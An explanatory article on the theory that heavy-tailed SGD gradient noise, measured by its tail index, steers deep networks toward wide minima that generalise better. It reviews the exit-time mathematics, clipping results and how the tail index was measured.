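# The tail index of SGD noise as an explanation of why deep networks generalise

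## What is the claim, and what must one know to follow it?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. It changes a network's weights in many small steps, choosing the direction of each step from a small random sample of the training data instead of the whole set. Sampling saves much computation but adds error, called noise, to each step. Practitioners noticed that noisier training often produces networks that do better on unseen data, even when less noisy training fits the training data just as well. Most theories explain this by the strength or direction of the noise. A theory from 2019 instead explains it by how often very large errors occur.

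Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that SGD noise has power-law tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. Under such noise, the weights usually move a little at a time but occasionally make an enormous jump. A jump can take them out of a narrow valley of the loss, however deep, but leaving a wide valley takes a larger and rarer jump, so training spends most of its time in wide valleys. Earlier researchers had argued that networks in wide valleys perform better on new data. If all of this is right, the tail index, a number that measures how heavy the tails are, explains much of why deep networks generalise.

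For the explanation to work, four things have to be true:

1. The noise is heavy-tailed.
2. Heavy-tailed noise favours wide minima over narrow ones.
3. Wide minima generalise better.
4. Differences in tail index explain differences in test performance.

Şimşekli and colleagues offered measurements as evidence for the heavy tails. They took the mathematics of jumps from existing probability theory and adopted the belief about wide minima, which they called "folklore". The statement about differences needs more support than the rest. If every network had noise with a tail index of 1.5, and this always led to a wide minimum that generalised well, that would help explain why SGD works at all, but it could not explain why one network generalises better than another. And if ordinary Gaussian noise leads to the same minima, heavy tails may be real but unnecessary to explain generalisation.

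### SGD and its noise

A network with weights w has a training loss f(w), the average of its losses on n training examples. The gradient ∇f(w) is the direction in which this loss rises fastest. SGD picks a random subset of b examples, the minibatch, averages their gradients to get an estimate g(w), and takes a step against it:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η g(wₖ)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate, and the successive weight vectors w₁, w₂, … are the iterates. The gradient noise, U = g(w) − ∇f(w), is the error in the gradient estimate at w. Its average over all possible minibatches is zero.

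The step size η and the batch size b control the strength of the noise. If the gradient on a single random example has covariance C, the average over b examples has covariance of about C/b, as long as b is much smaller than n. The update multiplies the noise by η, so one step adds a random displacement with covariance η²C/b. Covering one unit of "training time" takes 1/η steps, and the covariances of their displacements add up to ηC/b. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, concluded from an argument of this kind that step size and batch size matter through their ratio η/b, the noise scale. The noise also depends on C, which usually differs a great deal between directions in weight space. Noise with this property is called anisotropic.

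The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on unseen data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) and *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017), the term instead means the difference in test accuracy between small-batch and large-batch training.

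### The small-batch observation

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with minibatches of 256 examples, and again with minibatches holding a tenth of the training set. They ran each version five times, each time until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case. Test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six networks, though by very different amounts. On a deep convolutional network for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones. On a network for reading handwritten digits, it was 98.0% with small batches and 97.8% with large ones.

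They then measured the sharpness of the loss around the final weights by searching a tiny box around them for the highest loss. On the deep CIFAR-100 network, sharpness averaged about 13 for small batches and 422 for large ones. It was higher with large batches on all six networks, by a factor of about 9 to more than 200. They took this to mean that small-batch noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while large-batch noise is too weak to do so. The main runs used Adam, a relative of SGD that rescales the step for each weight, so they are not a pure test of SGD.

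Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with step sizes from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, and kept the networks that reached about 100% training accuracy. Networks with a higher ratio of step size to batch size, η/b, had lower curvature at the end of training and better validation accuracy. Those with the same ratio scored about the same whatever the batch size. They also ran an experiment in which they replaced a quarter or a half of the digit labels with random ones. Among networks that had fitted even the wrong labels, those with a higher η/b still did better on clean validation data. The ratio stops being a good guide when step size and batch size both get large. Past some point, the training curves of networks with the same ratio separate, and that point comes earlier with a smaller training set.

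Later work found that smaller batches are not always better. Smith and Le trained a small network on 1,000 digit images and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, which grew in proportion to the step size. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed much of the trouble with large batches to the smaller number of updates, and recovered the lost accuracy by training for longer. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that batches of up to 8,192 caused no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, when the step size was increased in proportion to the batch size. The ImageNet result fits the noise-scale account well, since this scaling keeps η/b constant. The result on longer training fits less well, because it suggests that part of the apparent effect of noise came from stopping training too soon.

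None of these experiments provides evidence about the tails of the noise. Jastrzębski and colleagues and Smith and Le both modelled the noise as Gaussian, and changing η/b changes the strength of any noise, Gaussian or not. The heavy-tail theory is meant to explain the small-batch observation, but the observation is not evidence for that theory over a Gaussian one.

### Wide minima and flat minima

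A flat minimum has low curvature. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the curvature along different directions, and at a flat minimum they are small. A minimum's basin is the region from which plain downhill motion leads to it, and a wide minimum is one whose basin has a distant edge. Flatness and width often go together, but a basin can curve steeply at the bottom and still extend a long way, or have a nearly level floor that ends close by.

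The literature often uses "width" and "flatness" interchangeably. Jastrzębski and colleagues define the "width" of a minimum by the trace of its Hessian, which measures flatness, and the sharpness measure of Keskar and colleagues covers only a tiny neighbourhood of the minimum. The jump argument depends instead on the distance to the edge of the basin. Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019) warned in a longer version of their paper, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, that curvature can be a misleading stand-in for width, because most Hessian eigenvalues near a good solution are close to zero whatever the batch size. The experiments that made wide minima attractive therefore mostly measured the shape of the loss close to the minimum rather than the width of the basin.

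The usual intuition for why flat minima generalise better is that the loss on unseen data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A small shift raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum but can raise it a lot at a sharp one. A related argument is that a flat minimum takes fewer digits to write down, and simpler descriptions tend to generalise.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a basic difficulty with using the width of a minimum to explain generalisation. A tiny network with output v · max(0, u·x), where u and v are weights and x is a positive input, illustrates it. Multiplying u by ten and dividing v by ten leaves the output unchanged for every x, so performance on new data is unchanged too. But a given change in v now moves the output ten times as far. For a squared loss at a perfect fit, the curvature along v is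 a hundred times greater. The edge of the basin in that direction is also ten times nearer, so defining width by distance instead of curvature does not avoid the problem. Larger networks with the same kind of unit allow the same rescaling.

This objection has been partly answered. Smith and Le compare each curvature with the strength of the penalty on large weights; rescaling the weights changes both, and the changes cancel. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), other measures that are unaffected by such rescaling have again found a link between flatness and generalisation. The paper nonetheless rejects a universal preference for flatness and ties sharpness to the complexity of the function that the network has learned. The evidence across networks is mixed. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) cites one large comparison that found a strong correlation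 in most cases and another that found it only for particular combinations of architecture and dataset. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that methods designed to seek flat regions can generalise poorly even on smooth convex problems, where one would expect the theory to be most reliable. Better generalisation from wide minima therefore seems to be a tendency with known exceptions, and those exceptions also apply to the heavy-tail explanation, even if its account of the noise is entirely correct.

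### Gaussian noise and α-stable noise

The case for treating gradient noise as Gaussian comes from the central limit theorem. If many independent random quantities share a distribution with finite variance, their sum, suitably rescaled, is approximately Gaussian, whatever the shape of that distribution. A minibatch gradient is an average over b randomly chosen examples, so its error should be close to Gaussian when b is large enough.

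The theorem fails if the variance is infinite, which can happen when the tails follow a power law:

P(|X| > x) is proportional to x^(−α) for large x

The exponent α is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, so the probability falls more slowly when α is smaller. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, and suitably rescaled sums approach an α-stable distribution with the same tail index. This result is a generalised central limit theorem.

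Şimşekli and colleagues used the symmetric members of this family. Apart from special cases their densities have no simple formula, so the standard definition goes through the characteristic function, which is the Fourier transform of the density:

E[exp(iωX)] = exp(−|σω|^α), with 0 < α ≤ 2

The scale σ sets the spread. At α = 2 the formula gives a Gaussian with variance 2σ², and at α = 1 it gives the Cauchy distribution. For α below 2, the average of |X|^r is finite only when r is less than α. At α = 1.5, for example, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The variance of a sample then does not converge as the sample grows, because eventually a new draw outweighs all the earlier ones. At α = 1 or below, even the mean is undefined.

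The same formula shows the effect of a larger minibatch. The average of b independent draws has characteristic function exp(−b·|σω/b|^α), so its distribution belongs to the same family, with the same α and a scale of σ·b^(1/α − 1). Averaging 64 draws shrinks the scale to an eighth in the Gaussian case, to a quarter when α = 1.5, and not at all in the Cauchy case. If gradients on single examples followed such a law, larger batches would make the noise weaker (for α above 1) but no closer to Gaussian.

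The difference in the tails is hard to appreciate without numbers. These are the chances of a draw landing further from zero than 10 or 100 scale units, on either side:

| Distribution | Beyond 10σ | Beyond 100σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (α = 2) | 1.5 in a trillion | below 1 in 10^1000 |
| α = 1.5 | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| Cauchy (α = 1) | 6.3% | 0.6% |

Ten scale units are about 7.1 standard deviations for the Gaussian, because its variance is 2σ². If a network has a million weights and each receives an independent draw at every step, Gaussian noise would produce a value beyond ten units about once every 650,000 steps, while Cauchy noise would produce about 63,000 such values in each step.

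Infinite variance must be an idealisation here, because a finite training set allows only finitely many minibatches. At any given weights there is therefore a largest possible error, and the variance is finite. The sensible question is whether the noise follows a power law over the range of sizes that occur in training. If it does, the natural continuous-time model of SGD is a Lévy-driven equation, whose noise can jump, rather than one driven by Brownian motion, whose paths are continuous.

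### Four things called "the tail index"

Şimşekli and colleagues assumed that the noise in every weight has the same tail index. If so, it hardly matters which numbers one collects to estimate the index, but if the index varies between weights, the choice matters a lot. Much of the later dispute comes from people measuring different quantities and calling them all the tail index.

Suppose we freeze a network's weights, draw many minibatches, and record the gradient noise in a grid with one row per weight and one column per minibatch. Each row shows the noise across minibatches, which is how the error in a single weight's gradient varies from one random batch to the next. The jump argument needs this noise to be heavy-tailed, because training uses one minibatch after another and a jump happens when a batch is wildly unrepresentative.

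A column pools the errors of many weights on one batch into a single sample, which can look heavy-tailed even when no row is. If every weight has Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of the weights and 100 for the rest, about one pooled value in 200 lies more than 7.1 pooled standard deviations from zero, compared with 1.5 in a trillion for a single Gaussian. This heavy tail comes from differences in noise scale between weights (anisotropy) and does not imply jumps. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, argue that evidence for heavy-tailed noise mainly came from columns and evidence for Gaussian noise from rows, and that the two sides therefore did not really contradict each other.

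The weights also have a tail index. In *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020) use the term for the heaviness of the tails of the distribution that the weights settle into after long training. They prove that this distribution can have infinite variance even in linear regression on Gaussian data, where the gradient noise at any fixed weights has finite variance. Heavy-tailed weights therefore don't prove that the gradient noise is heavy-tailed.

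Another exponent describes the eigenvalues of weight matrices. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, took the weight matrix W of a layer, computed the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, and fitted their density with a power law λ^(−α). When they cut the batch size from 500 to 2 on a small image network, the spectra of its fully connected layers went from looking random to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), they reported that the fitted exponents in large pretrained networks nearly all lie between 2 and 5, and that their average, weighted by the size of the largest eigenvalues, tracks test accuracy within families of similar networks. Because α describes a density, the corresponding tail probability falls as λ^(−(α−1)), so a spectral exponent of 3 corresponds to a tail index of 2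 for the eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney also say that correlations between ordinary-sized weights can produce a heavy-tailed spectrum, so the weights themselves need not be heavy-tailed. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, use a model in which this happens.

The exponents are easy to confuse because researchers write all of them as α and associate smaller values with better generalisation. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues treat heavy-tailed eigenvalues as a sign that the weights are also heavy-tailed, an inference that Martin and Mahoney decline to make. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) calls the eigenvalue exponent a "tail index". *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites Martin and Mahoney's work on spectra for a general link between heavy tails and generalisation, then moves directly to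 the 2019 claim that heavy-tailed SGD favours wide minima, although a weight spectrum does not directly show whether SGD jumps.

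## Why would heavy-tailed noise steer training to wide minima?

The 2019 argument replaces SGD with a continuous-time equation, calculates how long a solution stays near each minimum, and assumes that SGD behaves the same way. Mathematicians had calculated these times well before anyone applied the results to neural networks. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, were motivated by the Earth's climate. Greenland ice cores record abrupt warmings during the last glacial period, and an earlier analysis had found noise with a tail index of about 1.75.

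### From the SGD update to an equation with jumps

The derivation starts by splitting the minibatch gradient into the full gradient and the noise U:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇f(wₖ) − ηUₖ

The most general α-stable model would give every coordinate of U its own tail index and its own scale, and let the scale change as the weights move. Şimşekli and colleagues considered this too general to analyse and simplified it:

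1. Every coordinate has the same tail index α, wherever the weights are.
2. Every coordinate has the same scale σ, which they also treat as constant.
3. The coordinates are independent of each other.
4. The step size η is small enough for continuous time to be a good approximation.

The derivation also requires the noise at different steps to be independent. The paper offers measurements to support treating α as constant late in training, and leaves dependence between coordinates as an open problem.

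Under these assumptions, ηUₖ is a vector of independent α-stable draws with scale ησ. One can write that scale as a product:

ησ = η^(1/α) · σ η^((α−1)/α)

The first factor is there to match a known process. An α-stable Lévy motion L^α has independent increments, and its increment over a time t has an α-stable distribution with scale t^(1/α). So η^(1/α) is exactly the scale of an increment over a time η, and one step of SGD corresponds to a time η in the Lévy-driven equation:

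dw = −∇f(w) dt + ε dL^α, with ε = σ η^((α−1)/α)

The first term moves the weights steadily downhill and the second makes them jump. At α = 2 the jumps disappear, L^α becomes a multiple of Brownian motion, and ε is proportional to √η. As α falls from 2 to 1, the tails get heavier and the noise strength ε depends less on the step size η. Cutting η by a factor of 100 cuts ε by a factor of 10 at α = 2 but only by about 2.2 at α = 1.2. At α = 1 the step size has no effect on ε, and below 1 smaller steps make ε larger. Results about weak noise therefore apply to SGD with small steps only if α is above 1.

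*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) derives equations of the same kind for SGD in many dimensions and for Adam.

### How long it takes to leave a basin

Consider a single weight, with a minimum at 0 and a basin that extends a distance a on either side. The exit time is how long the process takes to leave the basin when it starts near the minimum.

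Brownian paths are continuous, so a process with Brownian noise has to pass through every point on the slope while the gradient pulls it back. It escapes the basin only when many small pushes happen to point the same way. If the edge of the basin is a height H above the minimum, the mean exit time grows like exp(2H/ε²) as the noise scale ε shrinks, which is known as Kramers' law. The full formula multiplies this exponential by a factor that depends on the curvature at the minimum and the slope at the edge.

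With Lévy noise, Imkeller and Pavlyukevich separate large jumps, which move the process by more than √ε, from everything else. Without the large jumps, the process stays close to the plain downhill path and soon settles near the minimum. The large jumps arrive at random, on average (α/2)ε^(−α/2) apart. Running back down takes a time of order |ln ε|, which is much shorter when ε is small, so each large jump almost always starts from near the bottom. It leaves the basin if it covers the distance a, whatever the height of the wall. A fraction (√ε/a)^α of the large jumps are long enough. Dividing the average gap by this fraction gives the mean exit time:

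mean exit time ≈ (α/2)(a/ε)^α

The exit time has an exponential distribution, so the chance of leaving the basin in the next interval of a given length does not depend on how long the process has already been there.

For example, take α = 1.2, a = 1 and ε = 0.1. Large jumps come about every 2.4 units of time, one in four crosses the edge of the basin, and the mean exit time is about 9.5. With Brownian noise at the same ε, the exponential term is about 22,000 for a basin of depth 0.05 and about 5 × 10^8 for a basin of depth 0.1. The Lévy formula gives the same exit time for both depths.

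These numbers illustrate the two laws and are not accurate predictions. The Brownian law omits a factor that, for a symmetric parabolic basin, is between about 1 and 3 in these two cases. The Lévy formula holds only if the process settles between jumps, but a parabola with a half-width of 1 and a depth of 0.05 pulls it back with a time constant of 10, which is longer than the gap between large jumps. The normalisation also differs. At α = 1.2, the process of Imkeller and Pavlyukevich has about three times as many jumps of any given size as the standard process in the SGD equation, so the formula should give about 28.5 for the standard process instead of 9.5. Şimşekli and colleagues quote the formula without this conversion. None of this affects the main contrast, that the Brownian law is exponential in depth while the Lévy law is a power of width.

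One unit of time is 1/η SGD steps, so the mean exit time is (α/2)(a/(ησ))^α steps. Each step moves a weight by ησ times a standard α-stable draw, and under a power law the chance that a single step covers the distance a is proportional to (ησ/a)^α. The mean exit time is inversely proportional to this chance, so leaving a basin amounts to waiting for one step that is long enough.

Şimşekli and colleagues used the contrast to argue against Gaussian models of SGD. If Brownian noise has the same constant strength in every direction, the process stays longer in a slightly deeper basin than in a much wider one, which conflicts with the belief that SGD prefers wide minima. This conflict arises only if the minima differ in depth, and Gaussian noise whose strength varies with direction can behave differently.

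### Two basins, and what a smaller α does

Exit times show how long the process stays in each basin, and therefore where it spends its time in the long run. In the weak-noise limit described in *Cooling Down Lévy Flights* (Pavlyukevich, 2006), the process behaves like a Markov chain that jumps between minima at fixed rates.

Suppose a barrier separates two basins. The minimum of the narrow basin is at a distance d₁ from the barrier and the minimum of the wide one is at a distance d₂. The outer walls rise without end, so only jumps towards the barrier matter. The process leaves the narrow basin at a rate ε^α/(αd₁^α) and the wide one at a rate ε^α/(αd₂^α). In the long run there are as many crossings one way as the other, which gives

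time in wide basin / time in narrow basin = (d₂/d₁)^α

This is the mathematical basis for the claim that heavy-tailed SGD prefers wide minima. The depth of the basins does not appear in it.

People often take the theory to mean that heavier tails produce a stronger preference for width. In this formula they produce a weaker one, because α is the exponent on the width ratio. The table shows a wide basin three times as wide as the narrow one, with d₁ = 1 and ε = 0.1:

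| α | Long-run share of time in the wide basin | Mean time to leave the narrow basin | Mean time to leave the wide basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 88% | 114 | 820 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 47 | 246 |
| 1.2 | 79% | 19 | 71 |

Heavier tails speed up escape from both basins, but more so from the wide one. The wide basin's share therefore tends to 90% as α approaches 2 and to 50% as α approaches 0.

Şimşekli and colleagues wrote, informally, that a smaller α makes the process more likely to jump into a wide basin. That can be true in a short run. If the process in the example starts in the narrow basin, it has a 76% probability of being in the wide one after 50 units of time at α = 1.2, and 35% at α = 1.8. After about 230 units, the process with α = 1.8 is more likely to be in the wide basin, because by then it has had time to reach that basin and its lighter tails keep it there.

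The statement can also be true when there are more than two basins, depending on how they are arranged. Suppose a jump goes over a barrier at a distance of 1. It lands beyond a distance of 4 with probability 4^(−α), which is 19% at α = 1.2 and 8% at α = 1.8. If the wide basin is far away, heavier tails help the process reach it. If the wide basin is next door, between 1 and 4, heavier tails send more jumps straight past it. (To calculate these probabilities one needs the edges of the basin where the jump lands. The formula that Pavlyukevich and Şimşekli and colleagues print has the edges of the basin it leaves, which makes no difference with two basins but does with more.)

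If the noise in two networks differs only in α, the theory therefore makes no general prediction about which should end up in a wider minimum, because that depends on how long training lasts and how the basins are arranged. This matters for the last of the four statements the explanation needs, that differences in tail index explain differences in test performance.

Most training runs also reduce the step size over time, which weakens the noise. Pavlyukevich let the noise amplitude fall in proportion to t^(−θ). If θ is below 1/α, the process keeps moving between basins, and its long-run share of time in each is the same as with constant weak noise. If θ is above 1/α, it gets stuck in one basin and the mean exit time is infinite. In SGD with step size η, the chance of escape in a single step is proportional to η^α, so if the step size falls exponentially, the expected number of later escapes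 is finite. The final basin then depends partly on where the weights were when the steps became small. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives approximate escape times for such a schedule, with a separate tail index for each weight.

### Does SGD inherit these exit times?

All of this describes the continuous equation, while SGD moves in steps of finite size. *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2019) examines how small the steps must be for SGD and the continuous equation to have similar exit times.

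One theorem compares an equation driven by both Brownian and Lévy noise with its step-by-step version. Up to an error, the probability that the discrete process is still within a distance a of the minimum after K steps lies between two probabilities for the continuous process, one for a slightly smaller neighbourhood and one for a slightly larger one. Taking small enough steps makes the error as small as one likes.

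The theorem strictly limits the step size, and the limit shrinks with longer runs and more weights. In high dimensions it falls faster than 1/d, where d is the number of weights, so going from one weight to a million can reduce the permitted step size by more than a factor of a million. The condition is sufficient, so SGD may also follow the continuous process at larger steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this at the step sizes people use.

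The proof also requires α > 1 and some Brownian noise. Nguyen and colleagues compare the probability distributions of whole paths by a change of measure, which does not work without Brownian noise. The permitted step size also shrinks to zero as the Brownian noise vanishes. The theorem therefore does not cover the original paper's purely heavy-tailed equation, even though that equation motivated the work.

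They ran simulations on a quadratic loss, using a step size of 10^(−10) to approximate continuous time and averaging 100 runs at each setting. The error in the exit time grew with the step size, as the theorem predicts. They then trained fully connected networks on images of handwritten digits to at least 90% accuracy and measured how long SGD with batches of 10 took to move a distance of 1 from that point. They added no artificial noise. The error again grew with the step size, and it grew faster in larger networks.

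The network experiment supports the warning about step size, but it is weak evidence for heavy tails. One would expect the error to shrink with the step size in almost any discrete process with a continuous limit, including one with Gaussian noise. Also, a ball of radius 1 around the trained weights is not necessarily a basin.

### Heavy tails with a limit on each step

Many training programs clip gradients, which means they shorten any gradient or update longer than a set limit. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise*, proved that clipping can make the preference for wide minima much stronger, even though it rules out the single enormous jump on which the exit law depends.

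The main results assume one dimension, finitely many minima, no update longer than b, and noise with a power-law tail of any index above 1. When the index is above 2, the variance is finite, so the mechanism needs power-law tails but not infinite variance. In the α-stable model, power-law tails always have infinite variance. A measurement that ruled out infinite variance would therefore refute the 2019 model of the noise but not this mechanism.

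If the nearest edge of a basin is at a distance r from the minimum, the process needs at least l jumps to get out, where l is r/b rounded up. A large enough noise value turns up in any one step with a probability of order η^α. The gradient then pulls the weights back over roughly 1/η steps, so each further jump has to arrive within that window, which has a probability of order η^(α−1). Multiplying these together gives the typical number of steps before an exit:

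steps to exit ~ (1/η)^(1 + (α−1)l)

With l = 1 this is (1/η)^α, the same dependence on step size as without clipping. Clipping barely changes how quickly the process leaves a narrow basin, but it greatly slows its exit from a wide one. Without clipping, the ratio between the times spent in two basins approaches a constant as the step size shrinks. With clipping, the ratio of the time spent in a basin that takes two jumps to leave to the time spent in one that takes a single jump grows without limit, as (1/η)^(α−1). Wang and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the share of time spent outside the widest basins tends to zero.

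Heavier tails again make the search faster and less selective. At a step size of 0.001, ignoring constants, leaving a one-jump basin takes about 4,000 steps at α = 1.2 and 250,000 at α = 1.8. Leaving a wider, two-jump basin takes about 16,000 steps at α = 1.2 and 63 million at α = 1.8, which is 4 and 250 times as long.

Wang and colleagues simulated a function with two narrow and two wide basins, at α = 1.2 and a step size of 0.001. With Gaussian noise, the process stayed trapped in a narrow basin. With unclipped heavy-tailed noise, it visited all four basins but spent more time in the wide ones. With clipping, it spent almost no time in the narrow ones. A factor of 4 is too small to explain that result, so the constants omitted from the power law must have contributed. The researchers also measured exit times from one basin at clipping levels that made leaving take one, two or three jumps.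 These times grew as powers of 1/η, with exponents close to the predicted 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6.

The theorem holds only if the process can travel between all the basins by typical exits, which use the fewest possible jumps. A small change in b can break this condition. In one of the paper's examples, the middle basin of three has its left edge 0.6 from the minimum and its right edge 0.9 away. With b = 0.5, reaching either edge takes two jumps, so the process can leave on either side. With b = 0.4, the left edge still takes two jumps but the right takes three. The process then almost always leaves to the left, and in the long run it spends almost no time in the right basin, even if that basin is the widest.

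The result is also hard to apply to ordinary training because the limit b applies to the update, after multiplication by the step size, and stays fixed as the step size shrinks. Training programs usually clip the gradient before multiplying it by the step size η. If they limit the gradient's length to c, no step can be longer than ηc. As η shrinks, crossing a given distance takes more jumps, so escape no longer happens through a few large moves. The theorem is therefore a better guide to designing a training method than to explaining standard clipping. Wang and colleagues used it that way, by injecting heavy-tailed noise into image classifiers whose own noise was not heavy-tailed at the start of training.

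*Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) extends the theory to many dimensions and to noise whose strength and shape depend on the current weights. It defines the width of a basin as the smallest number of clipped jumps needed to leave it, with downhill motion allowed between jumps. As the step size goes to zero, and on a suitably long time scale, the process converges to a Markov chain that visits only the widest minima. *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2023) had already described the joint behaviour of exit times and exit locations for such processes, with and without clipping.

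The 2025 theorem removes the restriction to one dimension, but its conditions are still hard to meet in a large network. It assumes that the noise can push the weights in every direction from every point. Minibatch noise is a combination of the gradients on the training examples, so if a network has more weights than training examples, the noise is exactly zero in some directions. And if a network fits every example so well that each one's gradient vanishes, there is no minibatch noise at that point to push the weights away from it.

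### From the theory to a real network

In a network with many weights, a basin can be wide in nearly every direction and still be easy to leave. Under the independence assumption, large jumps change one weight at a time, so the chances of leaving along each axis add up, and the narrow axes contribute the most. If a basin has a half-width of 1 along ten axes and 100 along another 990, about 72% of exits at α = 1.2 happen along the ten narrow axes.

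The escape argument does not rely heavily on the assumption that all weights share one tail index. Şimşekli and colleagues report an earlier result that, when noise has several components with different tail indices and is weak enough, the smallest index determines the exit time. Escape then depends on the width in the directions with the heaviest tails, and those directions could involve only a small part of the network.

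The theorems also describe a limit in which the noise vanishes and the waiting times grow without bound. A real run has a fixed noise level and a fixed number of steps, so it may stop long before the long-run shares apply. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) makes the general point that the minimum in which SGD settles depends on where it starts and on the time scale.

Şimşekli and colleagues themselves cite observations that SGD does not cross barriers in the loss, except perhaps very early in training. If so, the long-run share of time in each basin is the wrong quantity to use, because SGD settles in one basin early and stays there. They suggest that the important jumps happen in that early phase. Jumps could then still matter, but the two-basin formula would no longer describe the outcome. The exit-time argument also requires the weights to be resting near a minimum, which is least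 likely in that phase.

Flat directions are another problem, because the exit-time theorems assume separate minima, each with a loss that curves upwards or at least a gradient that points back to the minimum from every side. Deep networks have many directions with almost no curvature near a good solution. After a jump, the weights may roll back to a different point on the same valley floor, with different distances to the edges. They may also drift along the floor without crossing any barrier. Wang and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional function in which one basin has a line segment of minima, and clipped heavy-tailed noise still favoured the larger basins. This is encouraging, but a deep network has thousands of flat directions, not one short segment in two dimensions.

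Even if SGD finds wide basins, this explains generalisation only if wide basins generalise better than narrow ones. Most of the evidence on this concerns flatness, whose correlation with generalisation is mixed. Wang and Rhee also cite findings that methods designed to find flat minima improve performance on language, vision and graph tasks.

The success of methods that seek flat minima is stronger evidence that flatness helps generalisation than a correlation would be, because it comes from changing the training procedure. Sharpness-aware minimisation, one of the best known, tries to reduce the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. But changing the training procedure may affect more than flatness, and the evidence concerns only a small neighbourhood of the weights. Wang and Rhee point out that the theoretical support for the method is also local. It shows that the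 method moves towards flatter areas within a basin, but not that it finds the flattest of several basins. So flatness could help generalisation, and heavy-tailed jumps could favour wide minima, without the jumps improving generalisation.

The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues also applies to exit times. In the small network v · max(0, u·x), the rescaling brings the edge of the basin ten times closer along v. If the noise in v stays the same, as in the Lévy-driven equation, exits along v become 10^α times as frequent, or about 16 times at α = 1.2. In real SGD, the gradient with respect to v and its noise also become ten times as large, which raises the factor to 100^α, or about 250. Heavy-tailed noise would therefore drive the weights out of the basin much faster in the rescaled network than in the original, even though both make the same predictions.

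## How was the tail index measured, and is the method sound?

The exit-time theory applies to SGD only if the gradient noise has a tail index below 2. Şimşekli and colleagues estimated the index throughout training in many networks and found values far below 2, often close to 1. However, their procedure can give the same values for Gaussian noise, so the estimates are weak evidence for heavy tails.

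### The 2019 experiments

Şimşekli and colleagues trained fully connected networks and versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The fully connected networks had 2 to 10 layers, with 2 to 1,024 units per layer, and classified images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes). The AlexNet versions had 2 to 512 filters per layer and were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to the whole training set, and the networks had between several thousand and tens of millions of weights.

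The researchers ran each configuration with two loss functions and three random seeds, and neither the loss function nor the seed changed the overall pattern of results. The template in the released code, *SGD Tail-Index Analysis*, lists 972 runs for the fully connected networks alone. They trained with SGD without momentum or weight decay. They estimated α at the current weights every 100 steps, and most of the values they report are averages over the last 10,000 steps.

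For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the estimates were about 1.1 to 1.2, and network size had no clear effect on them. On MNIST they were also far below 2, and they fell as the networks grew. AlexNet's estimates instead rose with width. They were extremely low when the network was too narrow to perform well, and settled at about 1.0 to 1.1 as it widened.

The estimated tail index hardly changed with batch size in two-layer fully connected networks, and it stayed within a small range in four-layer ones. Şimşekli and colleagues took this as evidence against the Gaussian model, since a larger batch should bring the noise closer to a Gaussian.

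They also reported a pattern early in training in almost all of their experiments. In a nine-layer network with 512 units per layer, for example, the loss fell slowly for about the first 1,000 steps while the estimate of α dropped quickly. When the estimate reached its lowest point, accuracy suddenly fell, then rose again while the estimate stayed roughly constant. The researchers saw this as strong support for the jump theory, although they could not tell whether the weights had jumped to another basin or to a better part of the same one.

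The other evidence was a histogram in the conference paper, where Şimşekli and colleagues compared the lengths of the noise vectors for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the lengths of Gaussian and α-stable random vectors. The noise histogram looked heavy-tailed and nothing like the Gaussian one. In the longer version of the paper, they reported that this figure had mistakenly combined the noise from the whole of training. If noise is stronger at some times than at others, combining the lengths can produce a long tail even when there is none at any single moment. The corrected figure shows the first and last iterations separately. The noise histogram resembles the Gaussian one at the first iteration and looks heavy-tailed at the last.

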